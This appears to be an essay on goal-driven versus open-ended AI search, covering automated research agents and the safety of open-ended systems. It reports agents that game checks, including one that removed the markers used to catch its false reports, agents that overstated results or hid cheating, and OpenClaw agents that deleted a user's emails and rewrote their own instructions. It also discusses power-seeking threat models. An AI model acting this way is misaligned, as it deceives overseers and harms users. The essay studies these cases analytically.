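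OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, read the proof the night it appeared. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, she said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" in place of the ones specialists had been using. This was her first impression, and she found the paper almost unreadable. If her impression holds up, the model created an important stepping stone while pursuing a fixed goal, the proof of one theorem. The Manhattan Project's scientists did the same when their simplest bomb design failed.

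Defenders can also say that the conjecture was the real discovery, and that proving it came later and was easier. The history of the Riemann hypothesis, now one of the most famous targets in mathematics, supports them. Riemann was studying the distribution of primes, made a few attempts at a proof, and put the matter aside because "it appears dispensable for the immediate objective of my investigation".

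People arrived at the other two conjectures more deliberately. Valiant suggested the algebraic route because it might make the permanent easier to separate from the determinant, and researchers came to treat VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP. Aaronson and Ambainis chose their statement about polynomials because it would answer a question that Lance Fortnow and John Rogers had asked in 1998. Both cases show that people can find good questions deliberately, by working backwards from harder ones, though three conjectures are too few to show whether this is more common than finding them by accident.

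Conjectures can also set the wrong target. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n to the power ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. Many specialists were extremely confident that ω is 2, but Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI has proved it is exactly 9/4. For half a century, a researcher who aimed at 2 and judged each new method by its exponent would have had a helpful score. That score would then have stopped improving at 2.25 because no lower exponent is possible, not because the search was stuck in a local optimum.

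Like Apollo and the vacuum tube, these cases were picked from among the successes. No company has published a full list of the conjectures its models tried and failed to prove. Aaronson was surprised that his own conjecture was missing from the October release and assumed that OpenAI must have tried it. If the attempts ran into the thousands, aiming would still have worked, but at a success rate that nobody outside can estimate. Nor has anyone compared these models with equally capable ones that explored mathematics freely for the same cost. That would require people to judge the value of theorems nobody had asked for, which is hard to do fairly.

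### AlphaEvolve and its archive

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, does have a score to guide it at every step. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any new version and returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve then repeats a short cycle:

1. It picks a parent program from its archive, along with a few others as inspiration.
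2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, and a language model proposes changes to the parent.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program.
4. The new program and its scores go into the archive, where they can serve in later prompts.

The archive uses ideas from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind, and from "island" methods, which let several populations develop separately and occasionally exchange members. The language model makes the changes instead of random mutation, so most of them are at least sensible code.

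AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. Google also used it to write a scheduling rule for its data centres that recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

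These are solid successes for a guiding objective, and most are the kind that Stanley and Lehman would have expected, because the evaluator can measure a small improvement and the program needs only many small improvements. The matrix result also shows that counting multiplications was a good guide to better methods for small matrices but a poor guide to ω, the lowest possible exponent for large ones. If a program applies the 48-multiplication method repeatedly to blocks of a bigger matrix, the work grows with an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.79, compared with 2.81 for Strassen's method. Mathematicians had already reached about 2.37 with methods that are useless for 4 × 4 matrices.

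Google DeepMind tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time. In one version, the language model always received the original program, so it never built on an earlier find. This version did clearly worse on both test problems, which were about matrix multiplication and packing spheres. But the change removed both the archive and the use of scores to choose which programs to build on, so the test can't show which of the two was responsible.

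The developers also observed that, even when users cared about only one measure, asking AlphaEvolve to improve several often led to better results on that one. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work in different ways, and that seeing them together gives the language model more to combine. Goal switching brought the same benefit to the evolution of pictures.

Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, a similar system from later in 2025, gives some evidence about the effect of the archive alone. Its rule for picking parents favours programs with high scores and programs with few offspring so far. On a problem about packing circles into a square, this did better than always continuing from the best program. Both versions used the same score, so the difference was in how many earlier programs the search could return to. A useful further experiment would keep the archive but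 ignore scores when picking parents, on problems ranging from modest to ambitious. If Stanley and Lehman are right, ignoring scores should hurt results less as the problems become more ambitious, and should eventually improve them.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built with Clune, keeps an archive of AI agents that write software. Each agent is a language model plus the code that lets it read files, make edits and run tests. The agent changes this code, but the model stays fixed. The system tests each new version on a benchmark of programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The system can pick any version in the archive as a parent, but it is more likely to pick those with higher scores and fewer offspring.

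After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public software projects, and from about 14% to 31% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Newer models have since passed these scores, but the comparison between versions of the system remains useful. When the researchers removed the archive and always modified the latest agent, the system improved much less. Some of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. One agent, asked to reduce false reports of having run its tools, instead removed the markers that the researchers used to detect those reports.

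Always building on the best version is a fairer baseline than always building on the latest, where one bad change spoils everything after it. In another system from 2025, Maxime Robeyns and colleagues' *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, the highest-scoring agent so far wrote the next version, and the score rose from 17% to 53% on a selection of SWE-bench tasks. The two systems used different tasks and starting code, so their figures don't show which method is better, but this result does show that building on the best version can produce large gains on this kind of problem.

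A third system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), chooses parents by the performance of each agent's whole line of descent, because its developers found that an agent's own benchmark score was a poor predictor of how well its descendants would do. It reached better agents with less computing time than the Darwin Gödel Machine. Kistemaker and Whiteson had argued in the maze experiments that a candidate's prospects matter more than its present fitness, and this method estimates those prospects directly. Every estimate still relies on the benchmark, so the improvement came from using the same objective more effectively rather than abandoning it.

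### One plain number: prediction loss

Language models begin with pretraining, in which a program adjusts a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. The score is the prediction loss, which is −ln(p) for each piece, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct one. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one quarter gives about 1.39. Training lowers the average loss in many small steps, each guided by that loss. Few other searches have followed a single number so closely or on such a scale.

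Models trained this way learned to translate, do arithmetic, write programs and explain jokes, though none of these tasks was specified in the score. The loss falls smoothly as developers use larger networks, more text and more computing power. The relation is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about the same percentage.

People who favour objectives can argue that this settles the matter. Greedily improving a fixed score produced the most general abilities any machine has had, and the abilities kept improving as the score did. At this scale, the loss was evidently not deceptive enough to stop the search. Gradient training also explains part of the difference from the mazes, as it did with the Picbreeder skull, because it changes billions of connections at once and has many more ways around an obstacle.

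Stanley and Lehman's supporters can also claim language models as evidence for their view. Nobody who wanted a machine to write programs in 2010 would have scored it on predicting newspaper articles, and the models' abilities arose as by-products of a goal that did not resemble them. The transformer, the network design behind these models, came from work on machine translation in 2017. People also wrote the training text for countless purposes. On this reading, a model that must predict all of it faces something like a vast collection of different tasks, any of which may help with another, even though a single number measures its performance.

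The two readings disagree less than they seem to, because they assume different goals. The search reached low prediction loss by aiming at it, and researchers discovered, by watching what the models could do, that this loss was also a good stepping stone to a machine that can reason. Neither reading is compatible with the advice to have no objective at all. The case does suggest that the breadth of an objective matters as much as its presence. To test this, researchers could train equally large networks on narrower and narrower selections of text, with the same loss, and measure when the unscored abilities disappear. If the abilities depend mainly on variety, they should fade as the text narrows, even while the loss on that text keeps falling.

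## Whether research can be divided into bounded tasks

The conjectures that AI systems proved in 2026 had a definite test of success, because the proof checker Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Most research starts without such a test. If people can still divide it into bounded tasks, each with its own criteria for success, then AI systems that are good at those tasks could together carry out a research programme. But the programme could pass every test and still miss the most important discoveries if nobody can score the valuable steps in advance.

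### Drexler's case for division

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler argues in detail that research can be divided into bounded tasks. He describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, in contrast to the common picture of a single agent that pursues goals in the world. In his account, each service performs limited tasks, and together they could do anything a general agent could, including research and development.

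Building a new AI service is also a bounded task. Someone asks for a system that does a given job, on given machines, within a reasonable time, and the result can be judged on its performance. The same is true of building the system that builds it. AI research could therefore speed itself up without any part of it having an open-ended goal.

Drexler uses engineering design as an example. One service turns a conversation with a client into an informal description, and another turns the description into technical specifications. A third generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. New designs also go into a shared library, which resembles the archive in novelty search because a later project can use a design made before anyone had thought of that project.

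People keep an important role in this scheme, which is to guide research by setting objectives and assessing results from outside. Drexler distinguishes this from taking part in the research, which can slow it down. He also accepts that AI systems may need open-ended, curiosity-driven learning to acquire general skills, which they can then apply to bounded tasks. This makes his position closer to Stanley and Lehman's than it first appears.

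Part of Drexler's forecast has proved wrong. He expected efficient systems to lose abilities that their task didn't need, so that a good translation system would never plan a vehicle's route. Developers have since built general language models that translate, plan and write programs with the same network. But this doesn't refute the case for dividing research into bounded tasks, because Drexler also argued that a system with broad knowledge can have a narrow task, and one general model can do many such tasks.

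His account of guidance has a more serious gap. He suggests judging a new AI component partly by how well it performs when developers use it in applications. That works for something with an immediate use. The crystal chemistry of 1895 eventually contributed to computer memory, but nobody could have discovered this by testing it in the applications available at the time.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tried to list the tasks that make up AI research. It identified more than sixty, in six categories, and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The list is useful for tracking automation and shows that people can name the kinds of work involved. But it doesn't establish that completing many tasks of each kind would produce a discovery, since that also depends on which tasks someone chooses.

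### The argument that nobody can score the valuable steps

Stanley and Lehman's work suggests an argument against division, which can be set out as follows:

1. In a divided programme, somebody writes a pass criterion for each task before the work begins.
2. The criteria come from the programme's final goal, so a result passes if it seems to bring that goal closer.
3. The stepping stones to an ambitious discovery rarely seem to bring it closer until someone has made the discovery.
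4. The criteria will therefore reject most of the stepping stones, or nobody will set the tasks that would produce them.
5. The programme will therefore rarely reach an ambitious discovery.

The history of ferrites and the ancestors of the Picbreeder skull give some support to the claim about stepping stones. One exception is Levent Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis, in which he chose simpler problems because they looked promising for proving it.

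The weak premise is that all the criteria come from the final goal. Radio engineers could judge a vacuum tube by whether it detected a signal, without thinking about computers. A chemist can check whether a measurement repeats, and a programmer can check whether code gives the right output. These criteria come from the task itself, and a stepping stone can meet them even if its later use is unknown.

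A defender of the argument can rightly reply that somebody still had to decide that detecting radio signals was worth the effort, and that a plan to build a computer would have given no reason to do so. This is an objection to choosing all the tasks to serve one distant goal, but it doesn't show that the tasks can't have limits and tests.

The premise about timing is also less restrictive than it looks, because a research group can write each criterion after seeing the previous result. It then needs to know only what to try next, unlike a robot trainer who writes a whole series of graded tasks at the start.

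### Bounded steps with an open choice between them

A middle position is that every step can have a limit and a score, while the choice of steps has neither. POET's terrains have pass marks and Picbreeder's sessions ended, but neither search as a whole had a final goal.

Hughes and colleagues describe two conditions for open-ended evolution, from four that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014, that fit this position well. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and new individuals must create new ways of meeting it. For example, a tree that grows tall enough to reproduce also gives climbing animals somewhere to live. Similarly, finishing one research task can make possible other tasks that nobody could have described before.

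In the AI version of Picbreeder, Earle and colleagues ended each agent's session after 20 generations. This was only slightly fewer than the human average, so the limit can't explain much of why the agents' pictures were less varied than people's. The agents' choices, including which published picture they started from, probably explain much of the difference. The program showed them groups such as the top-rated pictures and the most branched ones, as the original website had done for people. But the ratings came from other copies of the model, so they were likely to reflect the same tastes.

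Critics can object that the middle position leaves out the hard part of research. They can argue that a scientist's skill lies mostly in choosing the next question and recognising an interesting answer, and that dividing the remaining work into bounded tasks is easy but achieves little.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 90 spent on tasks that have a pass criterion and 10 on deciding what to do and what the results mean. If AI reduces the 90 hours to one, the project takes 11 hours, about a ninth of the original time. Making the AI faster on those tasks cannot bring the total below 10 hours.

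Faster work also allows more attempts, which can partly make up for poor choices. If a good judge picks a worthwhile project one time in 5 and a poor judge one time in 50, the poor judge can find as many by running ten times as many projects. But somebody then has to recognise the one worthwhile result among 50, which increases the need for skill in judging results.

### Novelty search as a research programme

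Lehman and Stanley's own work on novelty search can show which parts of a real programme allow a criterion in advance.

| Part of the research | What they did | Could somebody write the pass criterion beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Suggested rewarding novelty instead of closeness to the goal | Only a weak one |
| Building | Replaced the score in an existing algorithm | Yes |
| Testing | Counted how many of 40 runs reached the exit | Yes, once somebody had chosen the maze |
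| Judging | Interpreted 39 successes against 3 | In part |
| Choosing what comes next | Opened the maze, tried a walking robot, added a measure of quality | No |

A criterion for the proposal could require an idea precise enough to program and different from existing methods, but thousands of useless ideas would also pass. Requiring evidence that the idea worked would have been too strict, because that evidence came only from the later tests.

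Building the new program is the easiest part to check. It must calculate the novelty score correctly on a few small cases and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The test also has an exact success criterion, which is that a robot must finish within a set distance of the exit. But the choice of maze largely determined how much the two algorithms' results differed, and the success criterion doesn't show whether that choice was fair.

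When judging results, researchers can use a statistical test to establish that 39 successes against 3 is very unlikely to be luck, but not whether findings from a maze the experimenters drew themselves apply to ambitious goals. They can investigate that with randomly generated mazes, which also allow an exact criterion, but only after someone has noticed that the original maze might be unrepresentative.

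The choice of what to do next is the hardest part of research to specify. Once Lehman and Stanley's method had solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, a target of more successes would have been nearly useless. They learned more by removing the outer walls, which made the method fail. A manager could have asked them to "find a case where the method fails", but many trivial failures would have met that criterion. Their later decision to compare quality among similar candidates helped start the family of methods that gave a damaged robot a new way to walk. That decision looks obviously right now, but it was one of many possible next steps at the time.

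### Agents with a score to improve

Recent tests of AI agents as researchers make it possible to compare work that has a score with work that doesn't. The clearest success comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, the agents had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score. Chen and colleagues measured progress on each one by the share of the possible improvement achieved:

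(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model whose benchmark score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, out of a maximum of 1, achieves half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across benchmarks. That mean is zero if the share for any benchmark is zero, so a method has to improve the model's score on every benchmark.

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again. For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

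For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

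The agents' scores rose while the variety of their methods stayed flat or fell slightly. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods relied on the same basic approach. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference. In two further runs, the agents could use only methods that an AI judge considered novel. Their benchmark scores were as good as before or better, but in a separate test of longer conversations, the novel method did much better on one fault and worse on the other.

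These results fit Stanley and Lehman's view that objectives work for modest goals. Existing research already suggested methods for each fault, and half an hour was enough to test one. People had also chosen the ten faults and checked that the benchmarks measured them. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents would have nothing to work towards if a new fault had no benchmark.

But a score isn't always enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an October 2026 report from Epoch AI, describes a test in which agents had to invent a new way to train language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model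 had seen SDPO.

Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its method slowed down training, and the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for time. The method also seemed to copy earlier work. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

This task, like the tasks of Chen and colleagues, had a clear numerical score, so a missing score can't explain the failure. The important difference may be that the agents had to find a new method instead of adapting known ones. Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original, so carrying out the idea was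 difficult too.

The standard was also demanding. The evaluators chose SDPO, a method developed by humans, after it had succeeded, and most researchers who set out to invent a training method would not match it either. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same resources and starting point and count their failures as well.

### Agents with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research tasks with no score to optimize. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers and asked agents to write papers good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's connection strengths. The other was how to warn users when a model that makes predictions from tables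 of data becomes less accurate on new data. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for the model, additional money for experiments, and six days, including an extension. The agents handled the engineering without help, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

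Both authors found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong once they had results. The agent studying personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches to the alarm, rejected all of them within 14 hours using weak tests, and decided to argue that no such alarm was possible. It kept to that conclusion even though it had more than 100 hours left.

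This complicates the middle position, which puts the open choices between the bounded steps. During a step, an agent also has to judge whether a test was strong enough, whether a bad result rules out an idea, and whether to return to an idea it dropped. A plan that has one agent test each hypothesis and another choose the next one will still go wrong if the first agent rejects good ideas on poor evidence.

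Archives in open-ended search solve what looks like part of this problem. Go-Explore saves earlier situations and returns to them, while these agents made small changes to failing projects and rarely started over. Kirgis and colleagues note that the agents could have started over by launching helper agents that knew nothing of the failed attempts. A system could keep a list of rejected ideas and require an agent to revisit some of them with better tests. This might reduce the number of ideas abandoned too early, but somebody would still have to judge whether the new tests were good enough.

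The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Requiring the agents to produce a paper may also have pushed them towards reporting a negative result instead of admitting that they had no result worth publishing. The lead researchers disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They tried to reduce these problems by publishing the reviews and repeating the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol. That model made many of the same mistakes but found a realistic dataset, which the first agent had mostly done without.

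### Scoring the choice of research

Two newer benchmarks are meant to measure research judgement. *TasteVal* (2026) tests the choice and interpretation of experiments. Its human experts all have the same computing budget, time limit and coding agent, and may not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempt each task, and the best attempt sets the human standard, which is therefore higher than a typical expert's performance. Still, the design is a good way to separate judgement from programming speed.

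*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests models' choice of research more directly. Six language models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas. The score measured how closely the proposals resembled what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models chose topics and methods similar to the researchers' but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Kirgis and colleagues' agents likewise began in sensible directions and then failed to develop them.

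Resemblance to next year's papers is an awkward test of Stanley and Lehman's argument, because a proposal that everyone ignored in 2026 would score badly even though it might become important in 2040. As a partial check, expert reviewers rated proposals without knowing which came from AI. They gave their lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that most of these were weak. But reviewers can also miss good ideas, as Mario Capecchi's reviewers did.

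*IdeaTaste* can score a choice only after a year has passed. These delayed scores are enough to compare models, and perhaps to train them, but a researcher has no pass criterion when making the choice. Building the benchmark also requires deciding whose later judgement counts.

### The task, the training or the present models

The nature of the work could explain the difference between these results. Some research has no correct answer that anyone can write down beforehand, and even experts disagree about its quality afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. But people sometimes make discoveries without a reliable score, so research is possible without one.

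Another possible explanation is training. Developers can check programs and proofs automatically millions of times, which makes it easy to reward a model for getting them right. They have no check that is as easy to run for whether a model abandons an idea at the right time. The agents' poor use of time also suggests a lack of relevant practice. In both main runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper finished hours before the deadline, although its own AI reviewer had just rejected it.

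The models were also improving during this period. Earlier trial runs without extended reasoning produced much worse papers, and Owen and Bye report that recent models score far better on their task than models from a year before would have. Models newer than those in the main tests are already available. The poor results therefore apply to mid-2026 systems and are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

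Giving agents the same research question with and without a score would help separate these explanations. All of the agents could try to build the alarm for falling accuracy, but only half would have a benchmark that graded each attempt. If that half did much better, the missing score would be the main obstacle. If both groups settled too early on weak ideas, the problem would be how the models explore, whatever the task.

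Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers might train better judgement by using AI reviews as a reward, since their AI reviewers identified many of the same flaws as the human experts. But both reviewed papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake in AI safety research, where work may look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice.

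Rewarding agents for good reviews would also turn the judgement of what is worthwhile into an objective. The agents already gave too much weight to one lenient reviewing tool, which recommended accepting their early drafts even though other reviewers found serious faults. With enough training, they might learn to tailor their papers to the reviewer, much as earlier searches evolved pictures that an image classifier confidently recognised but people did not. Several reviewers with different standards could make this harder, but only if they don't all miss the same faults.

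## Whether search without a goal is safer or riskier

An AI agent that learns to please a reviewer wastes money and misleads its readers. An agent that satisfied a flawed measure while running a laboratory or a power grid could do far more damage, and much of AI safety research tries to prevent this. Open-ended search has no overall measure to satisfy, so some of the usual worries don't apply to it. But without a stated goal, people also lose a way to check what a system is doing and to decide when it should stop.

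### Why the lack of a goal might help

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, retell a standard illustration of the danger of goals. A superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the planet's resources to do so, even though it can understand how trivial the goal is. It never stops trying to raise its paperclip count, which leaves out nearly everything people care about. Almost any final goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a machine pursuing one would seek power as a means.

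Unlike this machine, novelty search rewards a behaviour less once its archive holds similar ones, so concentrating on one trick brings little reward. The search also has no final state to bring about, so it has no obvious need for power. People can also choose which finds to build on, as Picbreeder's visitors did.

The argument about power works for an algorithm that only ranks finished candidates by how different they are, but not for an agent that plans ahead to produce as much novelty as possible. Such an agent would benefit from more computing power and from staying switched on, much as the paperclip machine would. A search without a final goal can also produce agents that have goals of their own. POET, for example, trained every network to cross a terrain, even though the search itself had no final terrain.

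Falling rewards also protect less than they seem to. They discourage a search from repeating a harmful trick, but a different harmful trick counts as new and earns a reward.

### Why it might do harm

An engineer can check a bridge design against the load it has to carry, but nobody can write an equally complete specification for a search meant to produce things nobody foresaw. The search also has no natural end, so it runs until someone stops it. If each find independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous find would be about 1% after 100 finds and about 63% after 10,000.

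The novelty score is itself an incentive, and it can favour extremes. In the archive of 20-bit strings, the strings at the two ends of the range scored highest. If a robot arm's behaviour function recorded how hard the arm pushed, the search would reward the gentlest and the most violent pushes. A designer could leave force out of the behaviour function, but then the score would not account for force.

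### Control, creativity and the example of evolution

Ecoffet and colleagues separate three things that can come apart in a search:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter really wants, which normally includes not harming anyone.
- The explicit incentives are the rules that the program uses to select candidates.
- The agent incentives are whatever the resulting agents pursue.

In ordinary search, the designer usually rewards the desired result directly, such as accuracy in a classifier. In open-ended search, the incentive is a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not design the products. They expect this indirectness to make open-ended search harder to control.

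Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced humans, who pursue other things. People enjoy food and sex because these helped their ancestors leave descendants, but they now overeat and use contraception. Ecoffet and colleagues partly welcome this, arguing that love, justice and creativity would disappear from a society that cared only about reproduction, and that it may even be desirable for AI agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them.

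However, humans are judging themselves here. A designer who wanted creatures devoted to reproduction would consider us a failure. An AI system that outgrew its incentives might move towards human values or away from them, and a single history of evolution can't show which is more likely. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the answer depends partly on whether objective moral truths exist for a reasoning agent to discover, which philosophers dispute. They also acknowledge strong support for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of ability could have almost any goal.

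The example is also poor evidence about search without goals in particular, because evolution applied much the same rule for billions of years, and safety researchers also use its history to warn about training towards a fixed objective. Agents may acquire unwanted goals under either method, but open-ended search widens the gap between what the designer wants and what the selection rule rewards.

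Animal breeding offers some encouragement, since breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations by breeding the tamest each time. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads devastated local wildlife without solving the problem. The breeders kept their animals enclosed and controlled which ones reproduced, while nobody could control the toads after their release. The breeders were also aiming at tameness, so the foxes show only that people can apply a goal afterwards to what an open-ended process has produced, not that people can do without a goal.

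### Risks at each stage of discovery

Hughes and colleagues sort the risks by how knowledge passes between AI systems and people.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates and acts | Finds have harmful uses, or agents pursue the wrong goal | Safer ways of exploring and limits on side effects |
| People interpret the finds | The finds become too complex for people to oversee | Automatic explanation, and systems designed to teach people |
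| People guide the search | There is no clear objective to adjust, and people miss important surprises | Human feedback, and alerts about unexpected finds |
| Society adapts | Feedback loops cause sudden crises, or harmful uses become entrenched | Rules that governments can change quickly |
| Everything interacts | Parts that are safe separately combine badly | Monitoring and fast, coordinated responses |

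Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, a system stops being open-ended for people once they can't learn from its output. Developers who want useful discoveries therefore have a reason besides safety to keep the system understandable, but it can keep running even if people no longer understand it.

The table also covers systems that have goals. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, although it was trained towards the fixed goal of winning at Go. The risks they list apply to any system that keeps surprising people, so we can't tell from the list whether removing the goal makes a system safer or riskier.

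### A safety check that expires

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that a safety check on an open-ended system can go out of date. They start from the definition by Hughes and colleagues, which is based on how well an observer can predict the system's output. They then add a measure of harm. Let Rₜ(A) be the harm that an observer expects from a find A after seeing the first *t* finds, and let ε be the most harm that is acceptable. The check fails to last if there are two later finds, number *t′* and then number *t\**, for which

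Rₜ(A at t′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A at t\*) > ε

For example, suppose an inspector has seen 100 machine designs and the limit on expected harm is 1. The inspector expects a harm of 0.5 from design 101 and 2 from design 200, so approving design 101 should not count as approving design 200.

This is sensible, but the formula misses the most worrying case. Both estimates come from the same observer at the same time, so this inspector already knows that design 200 is too risky. It would be worse if the inspector expected a harm of 0.5 from both designs and design 200 turned out to be disastrous, but the formula would not count that as a failure.

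The expiry also doesn't follow from unpredictability. A program could produce surprising chess problems forever without producing a harmful one. Novelty and learnability alone don't imply harm, just as Sheth and colleagues accept that they don't imply a similar condition about human values.

Their argument that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable relies on an observer who stops learning. Under the other half of the definition, an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting each later find. In the earlier example, the error in predicting find *T* after seeing *t* finds is *T* − *t*. An observer who stops learning after 100 finds therefore has an error of 900 for find 1,000. One who updates after every ten finds never has an error above 10, as long as the prediction for each find uses the latest update before it.

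But continued learning may not be enough. An error of *T* − *t*/2 also meets both conditions, because it rises with *T* and falls with *t*. An observer who has seen the first 99 finds then has an error of 50.5 for the next one, and an observer who has seen 999 has an error of 500.5. The error for the next find keeps growing even though the observer never stops learning. The definition allows both cases, so whether oversight can keep up depends on the particular system and the people watching it.

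Ecoffet and colleagues proposed an experiment to help measure this. Researchers would run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers. If the copies soon produced very different things, checking one would tell researchers little about the others.

Sheth and colleagues also describe a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They argue for it but do not prove it, and it can hold only for systems that are already close to the best possible compromise. For example, a developer who adds backups to a carelessly built system may make it safer without making it noticeably slower or less creative. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the trilemma. They want developers to analyse the risks before deployment, but they do not want to restrict open-ended research broadly.

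### What the OpenClaw incidents show

The clearest incident that Sheth and colleagues describe involves OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can connect to their email and files. A user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and lost that instruction. The agent then began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely.

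Sheth and colleagues write that the agent "continued pursuing its task objective" after losing the instruction. The incident is therefore good evidence about long-running agents but weak evidence about search without a goal. The researchers present it as an early sign of the problem and do not claim that OpenClaw is fully open-ended.

In another of their examples, an OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file guiding its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. A safety test run before the job started would not have covered the changed agent. Any system that can rewrite its own instructions has this problem, whether or not it has a goal. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) evaluates this risk by examining how agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools.

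### Cheating when the goal is stated

Systems with stated goals have a long record of specification gaming. Current AI agents still do this, but at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

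All these agents had tasks, so having a goal can't explain why one cheated in fewer than 1% of runs and another in more than 60%. Differences in how developers build and train the models must account for much of the gap. The results also depend on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

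There is no comparable figure for search without a goal, and there could hardly be one, because a system with no task has nothing to cheat on. It would get a perfect score on a test like Gray Swan's no matter how much damage it did.

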